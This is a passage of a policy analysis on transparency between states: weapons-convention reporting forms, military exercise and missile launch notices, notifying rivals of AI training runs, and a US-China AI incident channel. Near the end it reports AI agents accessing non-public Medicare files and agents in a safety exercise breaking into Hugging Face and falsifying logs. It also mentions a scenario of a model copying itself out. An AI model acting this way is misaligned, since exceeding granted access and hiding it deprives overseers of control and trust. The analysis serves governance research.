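More member states now submit the forms. Before 2021, fewer than half did so in any year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 submissions in 2023, when the number first passed 100, and 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. The number of states that had never submitted anything fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The support unit credits this mainly to training it ran with voluntary donations, and warns that the gains could be lost if the donations stop. If training in how to fill in the forms helped this much, reluctance to disclose can't have been the only obstacle.

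Most governments still don't let the public read the forms they submit. Shearer and colleagues found that states had published only 31 of the 104 forms submitted for 2023, excluding duplicates. As of August 2025, governments had restricted 65% of that year's forms to other member states. Even those states make little use of their access. In the workshop poll, 29% of officials said they never looked at other countries' forms, 30% hardly did, and only 7% read them regularly.

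Nobody knows how accurate the forms are, because the convention has no procedure for checking them or for asking a government to explain a discrepancy. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information, whether deliberate or not. Several doubted that governments would volunteer anything incriminating or anything that others couldn't already find out. Innocent errors are also common, because countries disagree about what counts as biodefence and small teams miss relevant laboratories.

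Private work is one of the larger gaps in the forms, which date from a time when large state programmes did most of the research that worried people. Biotechnology has since spread to universities and companies, many of which don't appear in the forms. Researchers can also do dangerous work in laboratories below the highest containment level. Listing all of these institutions and laboratories would overwhelm a country with a large biological industry.

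Filling in the forms helps a government even if no other country reads them. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that it had taught them what was going on in their own countries and whom to contact about it. Requiring governments to describe their frontier AI developers once a year would help with the sceptic's first condition, because they would at least have to find out who those developers were.

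### The programme that nobody declared

The worst failure of the forms involved a state's own programme, not private laboratories. In the early 1970s, around the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union began greatly expanding its secret biological weapons programme. Part of the work was done at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

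The Soviet Union submitted its forms while this was going on. In August 2025 the Russian delegate told the working group that his country had taken part every year since 1987, according to the United Nations transcript. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, and Russia acknowledged in its form on past programmes that offensive research had continued until March of that year.

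The Soviet government fully met the sceptic's first two conditions, since it owned every laboratory and could order any director to answer, but it didn't want others to know what the laboratories were doing. This is a reason to doubt that state control of AI companies would do much to make reporting honest. A record of regular submission is also poor evidence of honesty, since the Soviet Union would have ranked near the top in the late 1980s for reliably returning its forms.

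### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The forms refer to a rule that has no equivalent for AI. Under the general purpose criterion, the convention prohibits any use of biology that lacks a peaceful or protective purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the criterion covers all relevant materials unless their owner holds them for a permitted purpose and in suitable types and quantities. A suspicious government can therefore ask whether a declared laboratory fits its stated purpose. States have not agreed on what purposes a frontier model may serve, so even an honest description of one wouldn't show whether its developer was doing anything wrong.

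The convention also makes governments responsible for stopping anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. Article IV, as summarised by the United Nations (2025), obliges each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent such development. A government that discovers a private weapons laboratory must act against it, but no treaty obliges a government to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

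AI is easier to report on than biology in one respect, because a country has so few frontier developers that one official could phone them all in an afternoon. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, estimates that international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). He notes that each of the sensitive goods on nuclear exporters' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three.

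Yearly reporting suits AI badly, though. Governments' forms are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, so a model that a company finished in January 2026 would appear in a report in April 2027, by which time the company would probably have replaced it. The member states have also barely changed the forms since 1991. In February 2026 they discussed improving them but reached no conclusion. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia was still pressing for its own changes in August.

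One of Russia's proposals would require states to declare military biological work they carry out in other countries. Moscow has political reasons for raising this, but the gap in declarations is real, and AI companies would create the same gap by training models in foreign data centres.

Finally, the abilities of an unreleased model are worth a great deal to a competitor, while the address of a vaccine factory seldom is. Even in biology, commercial secrecy has blocked stronger measures. When the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001, its delegation said the text would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

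### Routes around the foreign ministry

Companies can share some information directly with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information on three subjects: exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. No official has to approve each message, so the third condition matters less. The companies also have a reason to share the first two kinds of information, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's.

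The Forum has not published enough about these exchanges for outsiders to judge how much companies share. An ability that could cause harm is often also a selling point, so companies are probably slower to report new abilities than new attacks. Competition law also limits what they can do with the information, since a warning is easier to defend than a joint decision to delay a product. All six founding participants are American, so the information they exchange may make models safer, but it does not inform the Chinese government.

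Agreements between companies and government testing institutes go further, because an institute can test a model itself instead of relying on the company's account of what it can do. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 provided for access to major new models before and after release. Foreign institutes can also get access by agreement. British and American testers jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The British government therefore learned about an unreleased American model largely from its developer, without needing a treaty or the power to compel anyone.

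However, these agreements depend on goodwill. The company decides which version to hand over and when, and can usually withdraw. If an institute publishes something embarrassing, the next company may be less willing to cooperate. Most importantly, the British are allies, and an American developer that gave a Chinese institute the same access would face hostile questions in Congress, even if it were legal. An evaluator embedded in the company would see more than an institute that tests a finished model, but would meet the same objection if sent by a rival government.

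Belfield starts from national law instead. In his plan, each government first requires its developers to report planned training runs, security measures, use of large data centres and safety test results. As risks grow, governments move from reporting rules to stricter requirements, and a developer might need approval before training or releasing a model. Governments then align their national rules. Their testing institutes compare methods and share information, such as a company's plan to begin training on 1 September, and governments turn the shared practices into standards at regular summits. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would eventually monitor compliance. It could start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published what they promised.

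One advantage of this order of events is that a rival can read a statute and can often find out whether a government enforces it, while a statement about one company's model may be impossible to check. Belfield mentions a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries' rules instead of inspecting companies. Under such a scheme, a government would promise only what it controls, namely its own laws and how it applies them. It could report, for example, that independent testers had examined every model above a given size that year. It wouldn't have to name the models, though others could guess which they were if the country had only three developers.

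Belfield's September 2024 plan assumed that national rules would keep getting stricter. The United States then dropped its federal reporting order, and the governments that had agreed at Seoul to define risk thresholds did not define them. The plan's main incentive for joining is access to advanced chips, which countries outside the scheme would not be allowed to import. That gives the United States and its allies leverage over importers, but it has little effect on a country that can make good enough chips itself, and none on the exporters if they break their own rules. Belfield concedes that the plan would be far less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large data centres less important.

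Mengesha proposes that governments collect emergency plans. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers. Developers, cloud providers and public agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to follow their plans. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions but could keep the individual plans confidential. An emergency plan reveals less about a company's products than a test result does, so a summary of the plans might face fewer obstacles in reaching a foreign government. Mengesha doesn't propose sending a summary to rivals, and his scheme would need an authority that companies trusted with the plans.

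### What private ownership makes easier

Companies also reveal things that armies would not. They have to sell their models, so foreign officials can buy access and test them. Customers want to know whether a product is safe and reliable, so developers have a commercial reason to publish system cards and invite outside testers. Several Chinese developers also release their model weights for anyone to download. In 2025 the American testing institute evaluated DeepSeek's models and published the results, without any notification from Beijing.

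Employees are another source of information. Researchers move between companies, start new ones and talk to journalists, so a company that hid a huge training run would have to rely on hundreds of people with other job offers to keep quiet. They can leave far more easily than Pasechnik, who had to defect before the West understood Biopreparat. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and California has since protected some of those who do.

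Companies publish what helps them sell, and those that signed the White House commitments described their models' abilities more readily than they reported safety evaluations. They also want to impress investors, so a rival government that relies on their announcements may overestimate them and hurry its own developers. Companies need not publish anything about models they keep for themselves. The information that leaks from companies reassures a rival government but also helps its spies. As developers tighten security to protect their model weights, honest observers will probably learn less about their work too.

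Public ownership would reverse this trade-off. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models in a joint project with companies, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to companies or a single state. Governments would then know about the training runs and could order disclosure, so the sceptic's first two conditions would hold. But the project would have fewer products to sell and more classified work, which staff could go to prison for disclosing, so China would have to rely much more on what the United States chose to tell it.

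## Notifying other states of large training runs

A government that knows about a company's training run and is willing to tell a rival still has to decide what to disclose and when. Diplomats have worked out these details for missile launches and army exercises since the 1970s.

A rule on advance notification specifies five things: which activities require notice (the *trigger*), how far ahead the notice must arrive (the *lead time*), what it contains, who receives it, and what others may do if no notice comes or if they doubt the one they get. The table shows these parts for the Vienna Document and for the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a politically binding text from 2002.

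| | Vienna Document (2011 version) | Hague Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns | Any launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket |
| **Lead time** | 42 days | None fixed |
| **Content** | Purpose, dates, area, command, numbers of troops and weapons | General class of rocket, time window, launch area, direction |
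| **Recipient** | All participating states | All subscribing states, through a website run by Austria |
| **After silence** | Any state may demand an explanation within 48 hours, then call a meeting | No procedure for checking |

The Vienna Document also has a higher threshold for observation. If an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must invite observers from every participating state.

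A notice with adequate content and lead time can still fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that it had told Russia about weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

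### Exercises declared just under the limit

Many states followed the Vienna rules. Between 1992 and 2012 they carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 other verification visits a year. In 2017 observers also attended Saber Guardian, an American-led exercise with about 25,000 troops. But in *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017) reports hearing from NATO officials that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991, although it had the largest armed forces in Europe. Litzenberger had just finished three years as a senior American diplomat at NATO.

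The best-known case is Zapad ("West"), an exercise Russia holds every four years. In 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 short of the observation threshold. NATO (2017) cites foreign analysts who estimated 60,000 to 70,000. Russia held other manoeuvres at the same time and treated them as separate exercises. Afterwards, the commander of its army told the news agency TASS that Russia had displayed "only part of the exercise".

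The announced figures also vary suspiciously with geography. Russia never announced more than 12,700 troops for its yearly strategic exercises in the west and south between 2008 and 2017. It announced 95,000 for the 2015 exercise in its central district and 100,000 for the 2014 exercise in its eastern district, both of which NATO describes as outside the document's area.

NATO is not neutral, and Western estimates differ widely. Estonia's intelligence service put the 2017 exercise at 100,000 troops. For Zapad 2021, however, Russia's own figures conflicted. It notified other states of about 7,500 troops, while its defence ministry announced about 200,000, according to the United States Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021). The ministry said that no more than 6,400 would manoeuvre under "a single operational command", a phrase from the Vienna Document's rule on observers.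 But Russia's chief of general staff said 20,000 troops were at one training ground on a single day, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021*.

Russia also made heavy use of the document's exception for surprise exercises. A state can't give 42 days' notice of an exercise meant to surprise its own troops, so it only has to give notice when the exercise begins. Litzenberger describes how a surprise exercise with 150,000 troops in February 2014 masked the occupation of Crimea.

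Before Zapad 2017, Russia's envoy to NATO, Aleksander Grushko, told reporters that Russia would allow observation if the exercises met the threshold, and "If not, not", according to the German broadcaster DW. His position had some support in the text of the document, which didn't define the term "single operational command". The rule seems to have changed how Russia counted troops more than how many it exercised.

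The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise* describes a more encouraging example. Belarus cut that year's Zapad military exercise with Russia below the notification threshold but said it would still inform every state and invite observers. President Lukashenka said the aim was to ease regional tensions, although Russia also had fewer troops to spare because of the war in Ukraine.

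### Ukraine's request in February 2022

On 11 February 2022, with Russian troops massed near its borders, Ukraine used its right to demand that Russia explain the purpose, location and end date of its military activities and give the number and types of units involved. Two days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had failed to respond and called for a meeting of all participating states within 48 hours (Ukrinform, *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*).

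Russia answered the request in a letter circulated after the deadline, which Ukraine rejected as late and without substance, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne. The many accounts that describe the request as unanswered are therefore nearly right. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that Russia's foreign ministry maintained the country was conducting no significant activity that required notice. Ukraine complained in a statement to the OSCE that Russia then stayed away from meetings on 16 and 18 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

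In February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. Two weeks later, Russian forces used Belarusian territory to attack Ukraine.

The procedure didn't prevent the war, and satellites had already shown the troops, but it forced Russia to either explain itself or refuse in front of 56 other governments. A state running a genuine exercise could have named an end date and sent its soldiers home then, but doing so would have disrupted plans for an invasion. Russia's refusal was therefore some evidence that it planned to invade, although a proud government with nothing to hide might also have refused.

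### The better record on missile launches

The Hague Code began with 93 subscribing states and had 145 by 2026. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that only about a third of members submitted their yearly declarations on missiles in 2005, but more than two thirds did a few years later. One reason was a simplified form for states with nothing to declare. The paper also reports that notices before launches have become general practice, but it does not count the launches that states did and did not announce. Maitre and Meyzonnade's institute runs an EU-funded project that promotes the Code, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some caution.

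Even the United States was slow to comply. When it signed in 2002, it said it would begin giving notice under the Code once a planned joint warning centre with Russia was working, as the Arms Control Association notes. In the meantime, it continued to notify Russia under a 1988 bilateral agreement. China, Pakistan and Iran have been reluctant to join the Code, but China has accepted narrower arrangements. It agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia in 2009, and told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. China might therefore prefer a bilateral exchange of notices about AI to a code open to all states.

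The Code has no means of verifying launch notices, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. It may work anyway because radars and satellites detect many launches, so a state gains little by hiding one, and an unannounced launch could look like the start of a nuclear war. A notice also reveals little about the rocket. Training runs, by contrast, are not detected within seconds, and an unannounced run would not leave another state minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A notice giving the size of a run would also reveal commercially valuable information.

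As with AI development, private companies now carry out many rocket launches. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reports that an official of the Code's secretariat said at one of its events that private industry was reshaping a field once dominated by states. Governments can still give notice of private launches because space law obliges them to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. An American company needs a federal licence to launch a rocket but not to train a frontier model.

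### American and European reporting rules

President Biden's reporting order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to tell their own government about any current or planned training run that would use more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model weights and what red teaming had found. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second.

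The last requirement would have applied to the hardware regardless of its use. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report each quarter on activities planned for the next six months. This would have given far more warning than the Vienna Document's 42 days. But the department had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the order.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they will normally know this before training ends and often before it begins. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify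 the model itself and fine the developer.

The EU's rule is also the closest thing now in force to an international notification requirement. American companies that sell models in Europe have to notify a foreign authority, and so would any Chinese company that sold models there. The Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified, but it has to protect trade secrets and has no duty to share the notices with other governments. Models that are not sold in Europe would probably never appear on the list.

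### How many days of warning

The amount of warning a threshold gives depends on the speed of the computers. Take again the cluster of 100,000 chips that run at 40% of 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. It reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days. The next table compares the 90-day run with one that uses the same total compute on a million chips, assuming that the larger cluster is equally efficient.

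| | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Time to finish (3.1 × 10^26 FLOP) | 90 days | 9 days |
| Warning before the finish if notice is due on passing 10^26 | 61 days | 6 days |
| Warning before the finish if notice is due 42 days before the start | 132 days | 51 days |

If notice is due when a run passes the threshold, most of the warning disappears as clusters grow. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would add less than three days on the larger cluster. Requiring notice a fixed period before the start works much better, since even an instant run would come with 42 days' warning. But the developer would have to report a plan, which might change. A company might intend to stop at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and keep going because the model was still improving, so the rule would also need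 to require developers to update their notices.

The assumed speed of each chip matters too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times the rate above. At that speed, 100,000 chips pass 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. Chips perform more operations a second when they use less precise numbers, so two honest developers could report different totals unless the rule specifies how to count operations.

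After a training run ends, developers usually spend weeks or months testing the model before they release it, so the public would have more warning than the table shows. But a company can start using the model internally as soon as it is good enough, and a rival government may fear that use most.

### Splitting and shifting a run

A developer could avoid giving notice by dividing one large run into several smaller ones, much as Russia did with its exercises. Suppose the rule applies to any single run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer stops its 90-day run every 22.5 days, saves the weights and starts a "new" run from the same file. Each of the four runs uses about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so none requires notice. The final model is practically the same, and splitting the run takes almost no extra resources.

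Drafters can close this gap by counting all the training compute that went into a model, including earlier runs that produced its starting weights. The developer would then have to give notice on day 29, during the second run. The EU counts compute cumulatively, and California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total.

Cumulative counting doesn't help if a developer trains several specialist models separately and sends each request to the best one for it. Each specialist might stay below the threshold even though the company sells them as one product. Drafters would have to decide whether the specialists count as a single model, a question similar to the one in the argument over a single operational command.

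A company could also move its training instead of splitting it, by using a data centre abroad or having a partner company do the early training. A notification rule would need to make someone responsible for reporting in each case, for example by requiring notices from both the country where the company is based and the country where the chips are. Duplicate notices would be a nuisance, but they would do less harm than a missing notice and would let the recipient compare two accounts of the same run.

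Other developers may stay under the limit because they don't need more compute. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model in January 2025, it surprised Washington, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Even if states had honestly reported every training run above 10^25 FLOP, Washington would not have learned of R1 from those notices.

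### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposes an agreement modelled on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement dealt mainly with nuclear accidents but also required warnings of some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that a similar agreement on AI could include notice of major training runs and of the deployment of new military systems that use AI. He thinks such measures are politically feasible partly because they avoid harder subjects such as export controls on chips. He doesn't specify a threshold, a lead time or what a notice would contain.

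A plan by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes further, calling for the United States and China to lead an agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. An appendix describes how governments might get there in stages. In the second stage, the two countries would notify each other in advance of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms.

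Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the ban itself and test ways to verify how each other's chips were being used. A government that supports a ban may welcome early notices as practice, but one that opposes it may refuse even a harmless exchange for fear that it will lead to a ban, especially if its data centre locations would later help others enforce limits. Ruhl's narrower proposal avoids this problem but offers less to a government that wants limits.

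Neither proposal explains what one government could do if the other failed to give notice. Either could include a right like the one in the Vienna Document, which lets a state request an explanation and requires a reply within 48 hours. A government might need longer to give a useful answer about a training run because it would first have to get the information from a company.

No rival governments are publicly known to notify each other of training runs. Some could be doing so in secret, but there is no public record from which to judge whether notification would work.

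### When compute is a poor guide

Critics argue that training compute is becoming the wrong trigger for notification, partly because algorithms are improving. A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute during *inference* (running the model) but adds none to the training total. Another option is *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs.

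Better algorithms alone could make a fixed compute threshold meaningless. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 / 27). It would then fall below both the American and European thresholds, although it would be just as dangerous.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Governments could lower the threshold each year, although this would cover many weak models and developers with no connection to frontier AI. A rule can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. If a company distils its own large model, it will already have had to give notice of that model. But if it distils a competitor's model, the competitor carried out the large training run, perhaps in another country.

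Inference is harder to cover because it involves no training run. Scher and colleagues would also require notice of deployments, and Biden's order had a separate trigger for clusters. Test results could also trigger notice, such as the first time a model completes a realistic cyberattack without help. They would track danger more closely than compute does, but they are available only after training has produced the ability.

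Compute is a useful measure for a notification threshold mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Missing a model that should have been covered matters less under a notification rule than under a ban, since setting the threshold doesn't imply that everything below it is safe. A government would still be wrong to become less vigilant because it has received no notices.

### The risk of speeding up a rival

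Besides frightening its recipient, a notice could give a competitor a deadline. If Washington tells Beijing that an American company will begin a 90-day run on 1 September, Chinese developers can work out that a stronger model may arrive in December. They might start their own run earlier or skip tests to release first. American companies would have the same incentive after a Chinese notice. The risk that rivals will respond this way also gives each company a reason to lobby its government against sending accurate notices.

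Less detailed notices would reduce the problem. According to the text of the Hague Code published by SIPRI, a state gives a missile's generic class and launch window, but not its design. A state could similarly give notice that a training run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP will begin in the next quarter, without naming the company. The two governments could also exchange notices on the same day, so that neither could adjust its plans after reading the other's.

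The harm also depends on what the recipient already believes. Developers often boast about their new data centres, so a rival may be preparing for a larger run than the one planned. An accurate notice could then slow the race a little. If the run was larger than the rival had guessed, the notice would be more likely to speed the race up. Governments would therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent about the runs that other states most want to know about.

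### False notices and what can expose them

Aumann's objection that a party may gain from being believed whether or not it tells the truth applies to any unverified notice. A government can misstate the size of a run or fail to report it. Under an agreement to notify, giving no notice amounts to claiming that no large run is planned.

The more honestly a state reports its large training runs, the more its silence reassures a rival. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company is preparing a run above the threshold. If Washington would report 90% of such runs and never invent one, its silence lowers the chance to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If Washington would report only 30% of them, the chance falls only to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.70), or about 23%. The percentages are invented, but they show why governments that distrust each other would learn little from a new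 exchange of notifications at first.

An unverified notice becomes more useful once the developer releases the model, because other states can compare the two. Suppose a government announces a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March, and in October the company sells a model that outperforms others known to have used 10^27. Foreign experts can test the model, study its price and speed, and ask the government to explain. The company may truthfully answer that it found a better algorithm. Outside estimates of training compute are also rough, so the comparison could expose a fiftyfold understatement but probably not a twofold one. Detecting a run that nobody declared requires other methods, such as satellite images of data centres.

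Comparing a notice with what a state actually does works best if the notice contains specific figures. American diplomats could challenge Russia over Zapad 2021 because its notification had listed about 7,500 troops. If Russia had announced only "a medium-sized exercise", the diplomats would have had no contradiction to point to. The need for specific figures conflicts with the argument for keeping notices vague to avoid helping competitors.

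A developer could resolve part of this conflict with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it would change if the file were changed. Before a run starts, the developer writes down its planned compute, site and dates, and its government sends the rival a vague notice with a hash of the plan. If a dispute arises after the model's release, the developer can disclose the plan, and the rival can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. The rival can't tell from the hash whether the developer followed the plan.

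The sender also has to face consequences if it is caught giving misleading notice. Russia's neighbours pointed out the same tricks after repeated exercises, and Russia kept using them. According to the theory of reputation, a government that wants future agreements on AI might care more about its record, but it would take several years of accurate notices for that record to mean much. The record would also cover only models that others can examine. If a company trains a model in secret and uses it only for its own research, there may be no release to compare with the notice.

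## Warning other states of AI incidents

States can warn each other about AI incidents that have already happened or are under way, as well as give advance notice of what a developer plans to do. Unlike advance notice of a training run, a warning about last week's accident gives a competitor little information about when the next model will arrive. Two governments may therefore both want incident warnings even if neither intends to slow down.

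States have the most to gain from warning each other when an accident looks like an attack. An AI *agent*, a program in which a model carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may break into a system that nobody told it to enter. The system's owner sees only an intrusion. If American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that nobody had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

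A model's error can also lead a government to use force by mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, relays a CNN report of a near miss. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

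### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and the two delegations met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. China saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

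President Trump revived the idea when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a warning system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). However, Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported the next day that Bessent had told CNBC both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line".

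China confirmed the agreement within a week. The White House published its account on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government followed a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts differ slightly. The White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI", and it describes the dialogue as already established, whereas China says the two sides agreed to establish it. But both governments say they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The channel is therefore better documented than the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after returning from Shenzhen, which appears in no written statement.

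In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met nine days later, Xi asked for closer communication on AI's safety risks, but the only document the leaders issued that day covered other subjects. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, then reported that the governments had scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November and were preparing it as part of their trade talks.

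### What the governments have left open

| | What they have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue | Which office in each capital sends and receives warnings |
| **Trigger** | Serious incidents involving a country's own models | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| **Content** | No public statement | Whether a warning names the model, the company or the cause |
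| **Start date** | They agreed in September to establish the channel | When it opens |
| **After a warning** | No public statement | Whether the recipient may ask questions or expect help |

The description of the trigger comes from Bessent's speech. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu's commentary describes the trigger as the main point of dispute. China wants equal treatment and doesn't want Washington alone to decide what counts as a serious threat to national security.

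Trade negotiators can reach their leaders quickly, but they are unlikely to understand a technical account of what an agent did. Relying on them also ties the channel to disputes over tariffs and chips. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). So far the talks have continued despite such disputes. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, but China still took part in the Manhattan talks twelve days later.

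### Which incidents would have triggered a warning

Two incidents from mid-2026 show why it matters what triggers a warning. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA.

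China wasn't involved in either case, but suppose the agents had entered similar Chinese systems and the warning channel had been open. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

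The most exact definition comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh deliberately exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

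| Trigger | Medicare files | Hugging Face | Chinese cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Probably not | No, because nobody boarded the ship |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, because the danger had passed |

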